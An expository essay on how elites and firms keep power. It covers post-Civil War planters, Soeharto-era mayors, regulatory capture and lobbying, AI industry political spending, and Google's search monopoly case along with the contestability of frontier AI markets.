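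The South's poverty is weaker evidence for the model than its laws are. Income per head was about 70 percent of the national average before the war and about half from the war until the 1940s. Labour repression probably contributed to this relative decline, since a region that keeps half its people from schooling and skilled trades is unlikely to prosper. But Northern manufacturing was also growing quickly and Southern farming had become less productive, so incomes could have diverged even without repression.

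### Families that survived: slaveholders and their descendants

Policy can stay the same even when different families hold power. After the American Civil War, new landowners in the South would have had the same interest in cheap labour as the old ones. The historian C. Vann Woodward believed that the war had destroyed the planters, and that the South's later industrialists mostly came from families that had never owned slaves.

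Jonathan Wiener tested this view by tracing planters through the census in five Alabama counties. Acemoglu and Robinson report that of the 236 richest planter families in 1850, 110 were still in the local elite in 1860 and 101 were in it in 1870. Of the 25 largest landowners in 1870, 18 came from families that had belonged to the elite in 1860. Planters therefore survived the war as a group, but individual families were much less secure, since more than half of the 1850 elite had dropped out before the war began.

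Ager and colleagues followed families across the whole South. Slaves made up about half of the region's wealth in 1860, though only 21 percent of white households owned any. Between 1860 and 1870, the median wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 percent, and wealth at the 90th percentile by 75 percent.

Ager and colleagues compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves, because slaveholders were much richer than everyone else to begin with. Most census records did not show directly who owned slaves, so the researchers classified surnames by how many slaves people of that name owned in each county, and also matched some households to the government's list of slaveholders. They linked about 200,000 household heads to the 1870 census, 350,000 sons to the 1900 census and 130,000 grandsons to the 1940 census, though their main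 comparisons used only the richer half of households.

Slaveholders' wealth had been growing faster than other people's before the Civil War, as the price of slaves rose, but by 1870 they had fallen behind. At the 95th percentile of wealth, people with slaveholding surnames had about 14 percent less than others who had been as rich in 1860. The loss from owning slaves was larger, because surnames are only a rough guide to who owned them.

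Their sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up with their peers by 1940, according to the final version of the study (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021). In the 2019 draft, the grandsons had overtaken their peers in education and occupation.

Marriage seems to have been more important to the recovery than inherited business skill. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and these connections could help them enter commerce or a profession. Inherited skill probably doesn't explain the recovery, since families with few slaves recovered much as large slaveholders did. So did families in towns, where the comparison group included merchants and manufacturers who also had business skills.

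By 1900 the census no longer asked about wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from a man's occupation and where he lived. A rich farmer and a struggling one in the same county would get the same figure, which could hide a remaining gap. The data for 1940 are better because that census recorded schooling and wages.

The recovery was also measured against other rich white Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, wealthy Southerners lost at least half their wealth by 1870, and their sons still bore about a quarter of that loss in 1900. Former slaveholders may have benefited from the vagrancy and enticement laws, but other white landowners could use those laws too. The study shows that families recovered, but not that they did so by investing in political power.

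### Families that survived: China after its revolutions

In China, elite families recovered even though their political opponents stayed in charge. The Communist government redistributed land in the 1950s, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 it tried to stop educated families from passing on their advantages. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) combined archival records with recent surveys and census data to see whether the effects of these policies had lasted.

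In the short run, the revolutions made the population much more equal. But people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn 16 percent more than others (17 percent in the first draft, *Persistence through Revolutions*, 2020) and have over 11 percent more years of schooling. The revolutions took away the grandparents' property, so ordinary inheritance can't explain their grandchildren's advantage. Alesina and colleagues find evidence that families passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that networks of relatives survived.

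The old Chinese elite survived in a different way from the Southern planters. It did not regain its land, restore its preferred policies or take power back from the Communist Party. Families can evidently recover some of their status without political control, so a rich family's recovery after a reform is poor evidence that it has captured the state.

Family trees of politicians can also mislead because one settler may have an enormous number of descendants after four centuries. Acemoglu and Robinson cite research by Samuel Stone, who found that 48 Central American presidents descended from a single conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro. To judge how unusual the presidents are, we would need to know how many other people in these countries descend from him.

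### Political control that survived: Soeharto's mayors

Indonesia offers a more direct test of what an elite can do with time to prepare for democracy. General Soeharto ruled it for more than three decades through a network of officials and soldiers that reached down to the villages. He fell unexpectedly in May 1998, after a financial crisis and mass protests. Indonesia held free elections in June 1999, but the transitional government let the district mayors Soeharto had appointed finish their five-year terms. A mayor appointed in 1994 was due to leave in 1999, while one appointed in 1997 could stay until 2002. New local legislatures then chose the next mayors, and from 2005 voters elected them directly.

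Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2017), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, used these differences as a natural experiment. They compared 129 districts by the year each district's last Soeharto mayor took office. That year depended on a schedule that long predated the fall of the regime and was unrelated to the districts' earlier public services, economic conditions or support for Soeharto's party, Golkar. They measured the results after all these mayors' terms had ended.

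| Outcome | Average | Change for each later year of appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor or deputy had ties to the Soeharto regime, 2005–2008 | 71% | +11 percentage points |
| Elected mayor had Golkar's support, 2005–2008 | 21% | +13 percentage points |
| Golkar's vote share, 2004 | 21.6% | +1.6 percentage points |
| Golkar's vote share, 2009 | 15.2% | +1.4 percentage points |
| Candidates for mayor in the first direct election | 3.85 | −0.28 |
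| Firms making illegal payments to soldiers or police, 2007 and 2011 | 14% | +2.4 percentage points |

In Indonesia, districts where Soeharto-era mayors stayed in office longer had fewer schools and health services for their population, but incumbents there were more likely to keep their jobs. Only about 12 percent of the Soeharto-era mayors won another term themselves. The old elite mostly kept control through other people with ties to the former regime.

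Martinez-Bravo and colleagues explain this with a variant of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Building political support takes money and attention, and rushing it takes more of both. A mayor with little time left works faster but achieves less in total. Studies of Indonesian politics describe how the mayors and their allies hired supporters into local government, paid brokers to buy votes, and made deals with army units. The soldiers helped them at elections, and in return the mayors let the soldiers extort money from local businesses.

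Nobody measured these deals directly, but the higher rate of illegal payments is what we would expect if such deals were common. The worse public services in the mayors' districts are hard to reconcile with the other possibility, that the mayors used the extra time to earn a good reputation.

Some of the results are less solid than others. The drop in the number of candidates comes almost entirely from districts whose mayors were appointed in 1997, which had 1.4 fewer candidates than districts whose mayors were appointed in 1994. Districts with mayors appointed in 1995 or 1996 hardly differed from the 1994 group. The measure of ties to the old regime is very broad, because it includes anyone who had been a soldier, bureaucrat or politician before 1998. Many capable candidates would have had such a background, so the 71 percent average may partly reflect experience. But experience alone would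 not explain why the share was higher where the old mayor had stayed longer.

The experiment supports the claim that elites gain lasting power when they have more opportunity to invest in it. It can't test whether elites offset democracy completely, because every district became democratic. But it suggests a drawback of gradual transitions, which some political scientists favour because they are less likely to provoke a return to dictatorship.

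### Constitutions written by outgoing elites

Before leaving office, an elite may also write the rules for the democracy that follows. According to Martinez-Bravo and colleagues, a 2014 cross-country study by the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that democracies redistribute less income when the old elite stayed powerful during the transition, for example when the new democracy kept the old regime's constitution. Their book *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) argues that outgoing regimes often design democratic institutions to protect their members and allies.

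One of the book's main cases is Chile, where General Augusto Pinochet's government introduced a new constitution in 1980. Under the rules Pinochet left when he gave up the presidency in 1990, each district elected two members to each chamber of Congress. The leading list won both seats only if it received twice as many votes as the runner-up, so in a contest between two lists, the loser could take half the seats with just over a third of the votes. The first nine appointed senators also owed their seats to Pinochet's regime. The centre-left won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, but the appointed senators left it without a majority.

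A constitution that favors the old elite lets it keep some of its de jure power. In terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the constitution limits the extra power that democracy gives citizens, so landowners or generals have less to offset through bribery or force. The constitution can also protect policies after the people who wrote it have retired.

The comparison across countries is harder to interpret than the Indonesian experiment. An elite strong enough to dictate a constitution may also be strong enough to block redistribution without one, so some of the constitution's apparent effect may come from the elite's wealth or its allies in the army. Chile's appointed senators did have an effect of their own, because they could vote. Congress abolished their seats in 2005, when the appointments no longer favoured the right.

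## How do powerful interests come to control the bodies meant to check them?

Capture occurs when interests steer the public body that should regulate or restrain them. A company may need to capture only one agency, or shape one clause in a law, whereas the landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model needed enough power to dominate a whole government. Capture lets an incumbent use the state's de jure power without winning an election, and can keep rivals out long after the incumbent has stopped serving its customers well.

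### What an industry gets from the state

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the standard account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that as a rule an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He started from the fact that only the state can lawfully force people to do things. An industry may want the state to use this power to give it money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fix prices.

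Industries tend to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money. When Stigler wrote, the US government limited oil imports through quotas, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of half that amount would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new carrier onto the main routes since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed trucking companies fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight.

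In exchange, the industry gives politicians votes and resources, including donations, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. Voters rarely organise against any one favour, for the reasons Olson gave. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries therefore makes ten determined enemies, and cannot count on support from the voters who would have disliked those favours.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to them. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not easily take over, and where roads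 were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation. The first two suggest that farmers and railways got the limits they wanted, but the link with better roads is weaker evidence, because a legislature serving the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on them.

His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and veterinarians, gave weaker results, which he admitted were not robust. Industries also did not get everything they wanted. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had political influence too.

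Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it became the standard citation for the idea. An essay on ProMarket, a website run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, objects that Stigler went much too far in claiming that regulation is "as a rule" acquired by the industry and run mainly for its benefit. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory further, now defends a less absolute version. A rule can protect both the public and established companies, as in two of his examples described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms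 of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business.

### Influence without bribes

Regulators often depend on companies for information. Even an honest official can make the decision a company prefers, because the company chose the evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as safe. After two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators for the US House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software.

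Officials may also hope to work for the industry later. In the United States, former federal officials and staff brought in 56 percent of the revenue of private lobbying firms between 1998 and 2008. Lobbyists often say that clients pay for their expertise. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) tested whether clients were paying for connections instead. They looked at what happened to lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress when that politician left office, since the lobbyists then lost their access to the office but kept their expertise.

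When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue, compared with similar lobbyists whose old employers stayed. In a 2011 draft, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated the loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical former staffer's practice. Revenue fell within six months of the senator's exit and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. Revenue had not been falling beforehand, so the lobbyists were probably not already in decline. The loss was 36 percent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and close to zero if the senator had been on neither of the two main budget committees. Departures from the House of Representatives had no clear effect on average, though lobbyists tied to its tax-writing committee lost 35 percent.

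This is strong evidence that connections are valuable to lobbyists, but only indirect evidence that clients get what they want. Clients may be paying for a chance to be heard, or for someone a senator trusts to explain a technical problem. The hope of a private job can also make regulators stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that government lawyers who later joined firms defending financial companies had generally pursued those companies more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill.

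Campaign money also buys access. In a 2016 experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who were campaign donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend if the group mentioned the donations. Evidence that donations change votes is much weaker, as Pierson noted. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns for national office in 2000 cost about $3 billion, while the federal government spent nearly $2 trillion a year. If donations reliably bought policy, companies should have been giving far more.

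### State capture after communism

After 1989, the governments of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had to sell state property and write new laws for a market economy, often within a few years. Some firms bribed officials to write these laws in their favour. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) called this state capture. They distinguished it from influence, in which a firm shapes the rules without paying anyone, and from administrative corruption, in which it pays officials to bend existing rules.

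Their evidence came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Managers reported how much practices such as the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court rulings had hurt their businesses, and whether their own firms had paid to shape laws. In the high-capture countries, which included Russia, Ukraine and Romania, more than a quarter of firms reported a significant effect. A low score doesn't mean that a government serves the public. Poland and Hungary had low capture, but so did Belarus and Uzbekistan, where private firms were too weak to capture a state that still dominated the economy.

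*State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later submission to a South African inquiry, reports that in high-capture countries, firms that paid to shape laws grew more than twice as fast as other firms. They were also over five times as likely to say that their property had become more secure. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast as in low-capture countries, where paying to shape laws brought few advantages.

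The firms that paid bribes were usually new private ones. Their property was less secure, and they bought protection to compete with large firms that had formal ties to the state, many of them inherited from communism. Those large firms already had influence and didn't need to bribe anyone. So capture often began as a challenge to incumbents. But once a few firms were profiting from half-finished reforms, they used their influence to stop governments from finishing them, and new firms then faced the same obstacles.

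The survey cannot fully separate cause from effect, since weak courts could both encourage bribery and slow growth. It also relied partly on managers' guesses about what other firms were doing. Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce the extent of capture by 15 to 30 percentage points. But countries that protect free speech and assembly tend to differ in many other ways, so the gain from civil liberties alone may be smaller.

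### How market power and political power reinforce each other

The economist Luigi Zingales extended the argument to rich democracies in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). He argued that market power gives a company both the means to seek political power and a greater need for it. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year more than it would in a competitive market, and a $20 million campaign would block a law opening the market to rivals. The campaign would pay for itself within three months. If ten firms already competed, and together earned only $5 million a year from the remaining restrictions, none would have reason to pay for the campaign.

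If the campaign succeeds, the monopolist keeps its profits and can pay for another. Zingales called this positive feedback the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Money buys political power, which is then used to make more money. He thought the circle's strength depends on conditions outside the market, such as the independence of the press and of prosecutors. Even a monopolist has trouble buying a favour that newspapers will expose and courts will strike down.

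The individual steps are better documented than the whole circle. The lobbying study shows that companies pay for connections, and the post-communist survey suggests that political favours can be very profitable where institutions are weak. To show the whole circle, researchers would need to follow companies long enough to see market power produce political advantages that then preserved it. Without that evidence, they couldn't rule out that a company is large and politically active simply because it is good at its business.

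### Whose preferences predict US policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence across the whole national government. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated support for each proposal among middle-income Americans and among those at the 90th income percentile, and recorded where 43 powerful interest groups stood.

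When Gilens and Page looked only at support among middle-income Americans, it seemed to predict policy fairly well. Once they also accounted for the views of rich Americans and interest groups, its apparent effect almost vanished. The government adopted a proposal about 18 percent of the time when one in five rich Americans supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Support from interest groups made a similar difference. Newspapers summarised the study as proof that America was an oligarchy.

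But rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method can seriously underestimate the influence of the middle when the two groups' opinions are so similar.

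Gilens and Page's main reply to this kind of criticism is that getting what you want because richer people also want it isn't influence. If rich Americans changed their minds, middle-income Americans might start losing. This is fair, and a near-even split is still surprising in a democracy where middle-income voters greatly outnumber the rich. But 185 cases provide little evidence of how large the advantage is. Their "rich" are also mostly well-paid professionals, so the study doesn't measure how much influence billionaires have. It also doesn't show how the rich win. Politicians might be responding to donors, or following their own opinions, since many of them are rich themselves.

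### What it takes to prove capture

A policy that benefits an industry may also be good for the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that people often allege capture without ruling this out. They propose a stricter test. An investigator must say what the public interest required, then show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

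Larger and older companies tend to win approval for new drugs faster, but that isn't enough to show that they have captured the regulator. Carpenter showed in a 2004 model that an impartial regulator could produce the same pattern, because it knows more about companies that have submitted many drugs before. A bias towards incumbents would count as capture only if the companies had sought it and it had made the regulator's decisions worse for the public.

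Another chapter of the book re-examines the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Many commentators blamed capture, but Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency was also expanding production and collecting revenue, as elected politicians had long asked it to do. Replacing officials who were too friendly with oil companies would not have changed those priorities.

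Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good. Strong capture is a reason to abolish or replace a regulator, while weak capture is a reason to repair it. The book examines possible repairs, such as publicly funded advocates who represent consumers before insurance regulators, and outside experts who make an agency less dependent on the industry.

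Capture can also end. Congress opened the airline industry to competition in 1978, over the objections of most large airlines, and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board a few years later. Trucking followed in 1980. Both industries had benefited from barriers to entry for decades, and lost them once economists, consumer groups and politicians of both parties had turned against the rules.

### AI companies and their regulators

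AI companies became major political spenders in 2025 and 2026. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that favours a single set of light national rules for AI, launched in August 2025 with over $100 million pledged. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

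The general election is on 3 November 2026, so as of early October it is too soon to say how either side's candidates have done. Even many victories would prove little, because committees often back candidates who would have won anyway. Close races would be more informative, particularly if similar candidates without the committees' money did worse. Showing capture would also require evidence that the winners then moved policy towards their donors and away from the public interest.

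Rival donors make it harder for one company to dominate, and Hellman and Kaufmann recommended competition for political influence as a remedy for state capture. But competition protects the public less on issues where the companies agree. For example, they might fight over safety testing but all prefer weaker liability for the harm their products cause.

The struggle over state AI laws is a better test, because it has already produced decisions. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. Parts of the industry favoured the ban, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate vote is evidence against the view that the industry has captured Congress.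 The executive order is closer to what some companies wanted, but Trump had his own reasons for opposing state regulation, including competition with China.

Overriding state laws would not necessarily harm the public. Fifty sets of state rules are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies, and a strong national law could protect people better than most of the state laws it replaced. Overriding them without setting a national standard would leave a gap in protection. If companies had deliberately caused that gap, and the lost protections were worth more than they cost, it would fit what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against rivals.

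Company support for California's SB 813 is similarly ambiguous. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems as safe. Developers of certified systems would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Private certifiers might know far more about AI than state officials. But if developers could choose and pay their certifier, they could favour a lenient one and gain the legal protection with little effort. It would be evidence of capture if certifiers approved systems that independent testers judged unsafe, and companies had lobbied for the terms that allowed this.

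In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a model that helps explain when such measures reduce harm. In the model, a company meets a visible standard, such as publishing documents about its system, and then decides how much to spend on real safety. It spends more if it expects a regulator to obtain evidence of harm and punish it.

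In their illustrative example, a system with no safety measures would cause harm 60 percent of the time. If customers can't easily switch suppliers and nobody independent can audit the company, the risk falls only to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, because customers have more reason to monitor a supplier they could leave. Adding strong independent audits eliminates the risk. But every improvement depends on penalties. Without them, and without lawsuits or incident reports to put pressure on the company, the risk in the model stays at 60 percent even if auditors see everything. Real companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, so an external auditor could make some difference by publishing its findings.

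A voluntary accord is relevant to a charge of capture if it displaced a binding law that would have served the public better. Signing one is not capture in itself, since companies can make promises without controlling anyone. Investigators would need to know which laws officials were preparing before the accord, why they dropped them, and what the companies had asked for. They could find this in drafts, meeting records and emails, but governments and companies often keep those private for years.

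## What makes a dominant firm hard to displace?

A company can keep rivals out without capturing a regulator. How badly it can treat its customers depends on how easily another firm could win them over. In *Contestable Markets* (1982), the economist William Baumol argued that even a monopolist has to behave well if other firms can enter and leave its market at no cost.

Suppose one airline serves a route at a cost of $100 per passenger and charges $130. A rival flies in a plane, charges $120 and makes $20 on each passenger. When the first airline cuts its fare, the rival moves its plane to another route without losing anything. The first airline expects this, so it keeps its fare close to $100 even though nobody has entered.

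The argument depends on firms being able to leave a market cheaply. A cost is sunk if a firm can't recover it by leaving. An airline can sell a $50 million plane or use it elsewhere, so that cost isn't sunk, but the $5 million it spends advertising the new route is. If the incumbent can cut its fare to $100 within days, the rival will never earn that $5 million back, so it doesn't enter and the fare stays at $130.

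Airlines were a favourite example of contestable markets in the years after Congress deregulated them in 1978. But fares were higher on routes with fewer carriers, so potential rivals restrained incumbents less than actual ones did. The threat of entry still had some effect. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2008) studied routes where the low-cost airline Southwest served both airports but did not yet fly between them. More than half of Southwest's effect on the incumbents' fares came before its first flight on the route. The incumbents had charged more before Southwest became a credible entrant, even though other airlines were already legally free to enter.

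### What keeps entrants out

Switching costs are what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to move files and learn new software. If changing accounting programs costs a business $600 per employee, a rival has to offer at least $600 more in value per employee, through a lower price or a better program. New businesses have nothing to move, so an entrant has a better chance in a growing market, where more of the customers are new.

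A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. A messaging app is useless to someone whose friends all use another one. The whole group might prefer to switch together, but each member would lose by going first, which is another collective action problem. Network effects are weaker when people can use two products at once. People could join Facebook without leaving MySpace, and Facebook overtook MySpace in the United States in 2009.

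Data can create a similar loop. A company learns how to improve its product from the way people use it, and the improvements attract more users. As with the Pólya urn, a lot depends on the strength of the feedback. If a company learns far less from its billionth search than it did from its millionth, a small rival can nearly catch up with modest amounts of data. If the leader keeps learning from rare searches, it may stay ahead.

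An incumbent can also buy a young rival. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a medicine, and a small firm is developing a competing drug. The new drug would earn the small firm $40 million a year and reduce the incumbent's profit to $50 million. Stopping the new drug is worth $50 million a year to the incumbent, more than the developer would earn from it, so both can gain from a sale. Afterwards the incumbent has little reason to finish the project, because many of the new drug's sales would replace sales of its old one.

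In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma used data on more than 16,000 drug projects to test whether companies buy competing projects to end them. Buyers were 23.4 percent less likely to continue a project if they already had a drug of the same type that worked by the same mechanism. The effect was strongest where the buyer faced little competition or had years left on its patents. The researchers estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were made to end a competing project. These deals were also unusually likely to fall just below the size at which companies must notify the US antitrust authorities.

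So most acquisitions were not of this kind. The hope of selling to a large company is also one reason people start small ones. Technology companies tend to keep what they buy. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and expanded it, so courts can only guess whether Instagram would have become a serious rival on its own. In November 2025 a judge rejected the US government's claim that Facebook's owner, Meta, held an illegal monopoly, partly because TikTok had become a strong competitor.

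### How Google kept its lead in search

Internet search combines several of these obstacles. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. American law lets a company win a monopoly with a better product but forbids it to keep that monopoly by excluding rivals.

Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to almost 90 percent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had 6 percent. Throughout that time Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. These contracts cost Google $26.3 billion in 2021, nearly four times as much as everything else it spent on search, according to the trial court's findings set out in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).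 The court also found that about half of all US searches went through the defaults covered by the contracts, and another 20 percent came from people who had downloaded Google's own browser, Chrome.

Google paid Apple the most. Their first agreement let Apple offer other search engines too, but in 2005 Google feared losing its place to Yahoo and began sharing advertising revenue in return for being the only default. Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and again in 2012, and Google refused to pay without exclusivity. By 2022 Google was paying Apple $20 billion a year. Apple was one of Google's likeliest challengers, and Mehta found that it had the capacity to launch its own search engine but that the payments also discouraged it from doing so.

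Being the default search engine brought more searches to Google, and those searches gave it more data. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. It trained one of its ranking systems on 13 months of user data, which would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect. Better results and more advertising revenue then helped Google pay for the next round of default contracts.

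Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised money, hired good engineers, built its own index of the web and could answer 60 percent of queries without outside help. But it could not get efficient distribution and closed within four years. Investors came to treat search as a "no fly zone". Google often raised the price of text advertisements by 5 to 15 percent at a time and set prices without considering what competitors charged, which a monopolist in one of Baumol's contestable markets could not do.

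Google disputes that any of this was exclusion. In its appeal, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, it argues that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, chose Google because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most money. Few people ever change the default, which Google can cite as evidence that users are satisfied and the government can cite as evidence that they never made a choice.

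### Do people prefer Google, or just leave it on?

Hunt Allcott and four colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment with American desktop users. Requiring some Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the trouble of changing a setting does not explain why most people stayed with Google.

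The researchers paid other users to try Bing for two weeks. Afterwards these users thought better of Bing, and 33 percent chose to keep using it. Evidently many people had underestimated a product they had hardly used. The researchers switched the default from Google to Bing for another group, and many of these users never changed it back, apparently because they weren't paying attention.

Allcott and colleagues combined the results in a model and estimated that Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs about quality, paid attention and could switch without effort. That would be a very large gain for Bing, but Google would still be far ahead. Most people in the study preferred Google as it was at the time.

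The experiment does not settle whether the contracts were harmful. Google might be better partly because its contracts kept a decade of data from others, and an experiment on today's users can't recreate the search engines that might have existed without those contracts. The trial court also found that defaults have a stronger effect on phones, which the experiment did not cover. But the researchers' analysis suggests that giving Google's search data to Microsoft would have only a limited effect on market shares, whereas Mehta considered such data essential to improving a search engine.

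### The remedies, and the arrival of chatbots

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. For six years, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) prohibits Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome and AI assistants. Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results. It must also supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years while they develop their own. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its queries, and the limit then falls.

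The judge refused the government's two boldest requests, so Google can keep Chrome and can go on paying to be the default search engine as long as the contracts are not exclusive. He accepted that distributors would probably stay with Google because it could pay them more, but he feared that banning the payments would badly hurt companies that depended on them.

A rival that is allowed to bid for a default position may still be unable to win it. Suppose the default position on a phone brings in a billion searches a year. If Google earns 5 cents per search, it can pay up to $50 million for the position. A rival with equally good results but fewer advertisers might earn 3 cents per search, and could not pay more than $30 million without losing money.

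Generative AI had changed the judge's view of who such rivals might be. No witness at the original trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but they were central to the hearing on remedies. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were asking chatbots instead. He thought AI companies had a chance to compete with Google, while older search engines did not. Mehta therefore made AI companies eligible for the shared data and results. He was also more willing to tolerate continued payments, because AI companies had more money to bid for defaults than earlier rivals had.

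Other evidence in the opinion makes the threat look smaller. Chatbots were not yet much used to find a particular website or to shop, and advertising money comes mainly from shopping searches. Google had also put AI-written summaries above its search results, and its American searches had since risen by 1.5 to 2 percent. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that the judge underestimated Google's ability to use its hold on search to dominate generative AI as well. The record gives this some support. OpenAI had asked to use Google's search results to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate, and Google had declined, although it made such an arrangement with Meta. If the new judgment takes effect, it should make such refusals harder.

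So far it has barely done so. The remedies came into force on 3 February 2026, but in May MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to hand over any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reported that Mehta was still worried about the delay at the end of October. The delay helps Google because it collects more data every month.

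Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. The US Department of Justice and the states have dropped their demand that Google sell Chrome but are again asking for a ban on payments. They argue that the law required the judge to ensure that competition would return before he weighed the harm to Google's partners. The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

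### Is frontier AI contestable?

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete fiercely. At the hearing on remedies, a Google executive said that no model was ever far ahead and each new release slightly beat the last. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but public rankings from the time show the same pattern. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from unnamed models, GPT-4 and its successors kept OpenAI in first place for most of a year. Between March 2024 and March 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each took the lead at some point. The ranking is imperfect because some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

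Followers have also caught up quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models overall. A new company can build a product on an open-weight model without training its own. Perplexity, an AI search company, did this with models from Meta and DeepSeek, and its valuation rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024.

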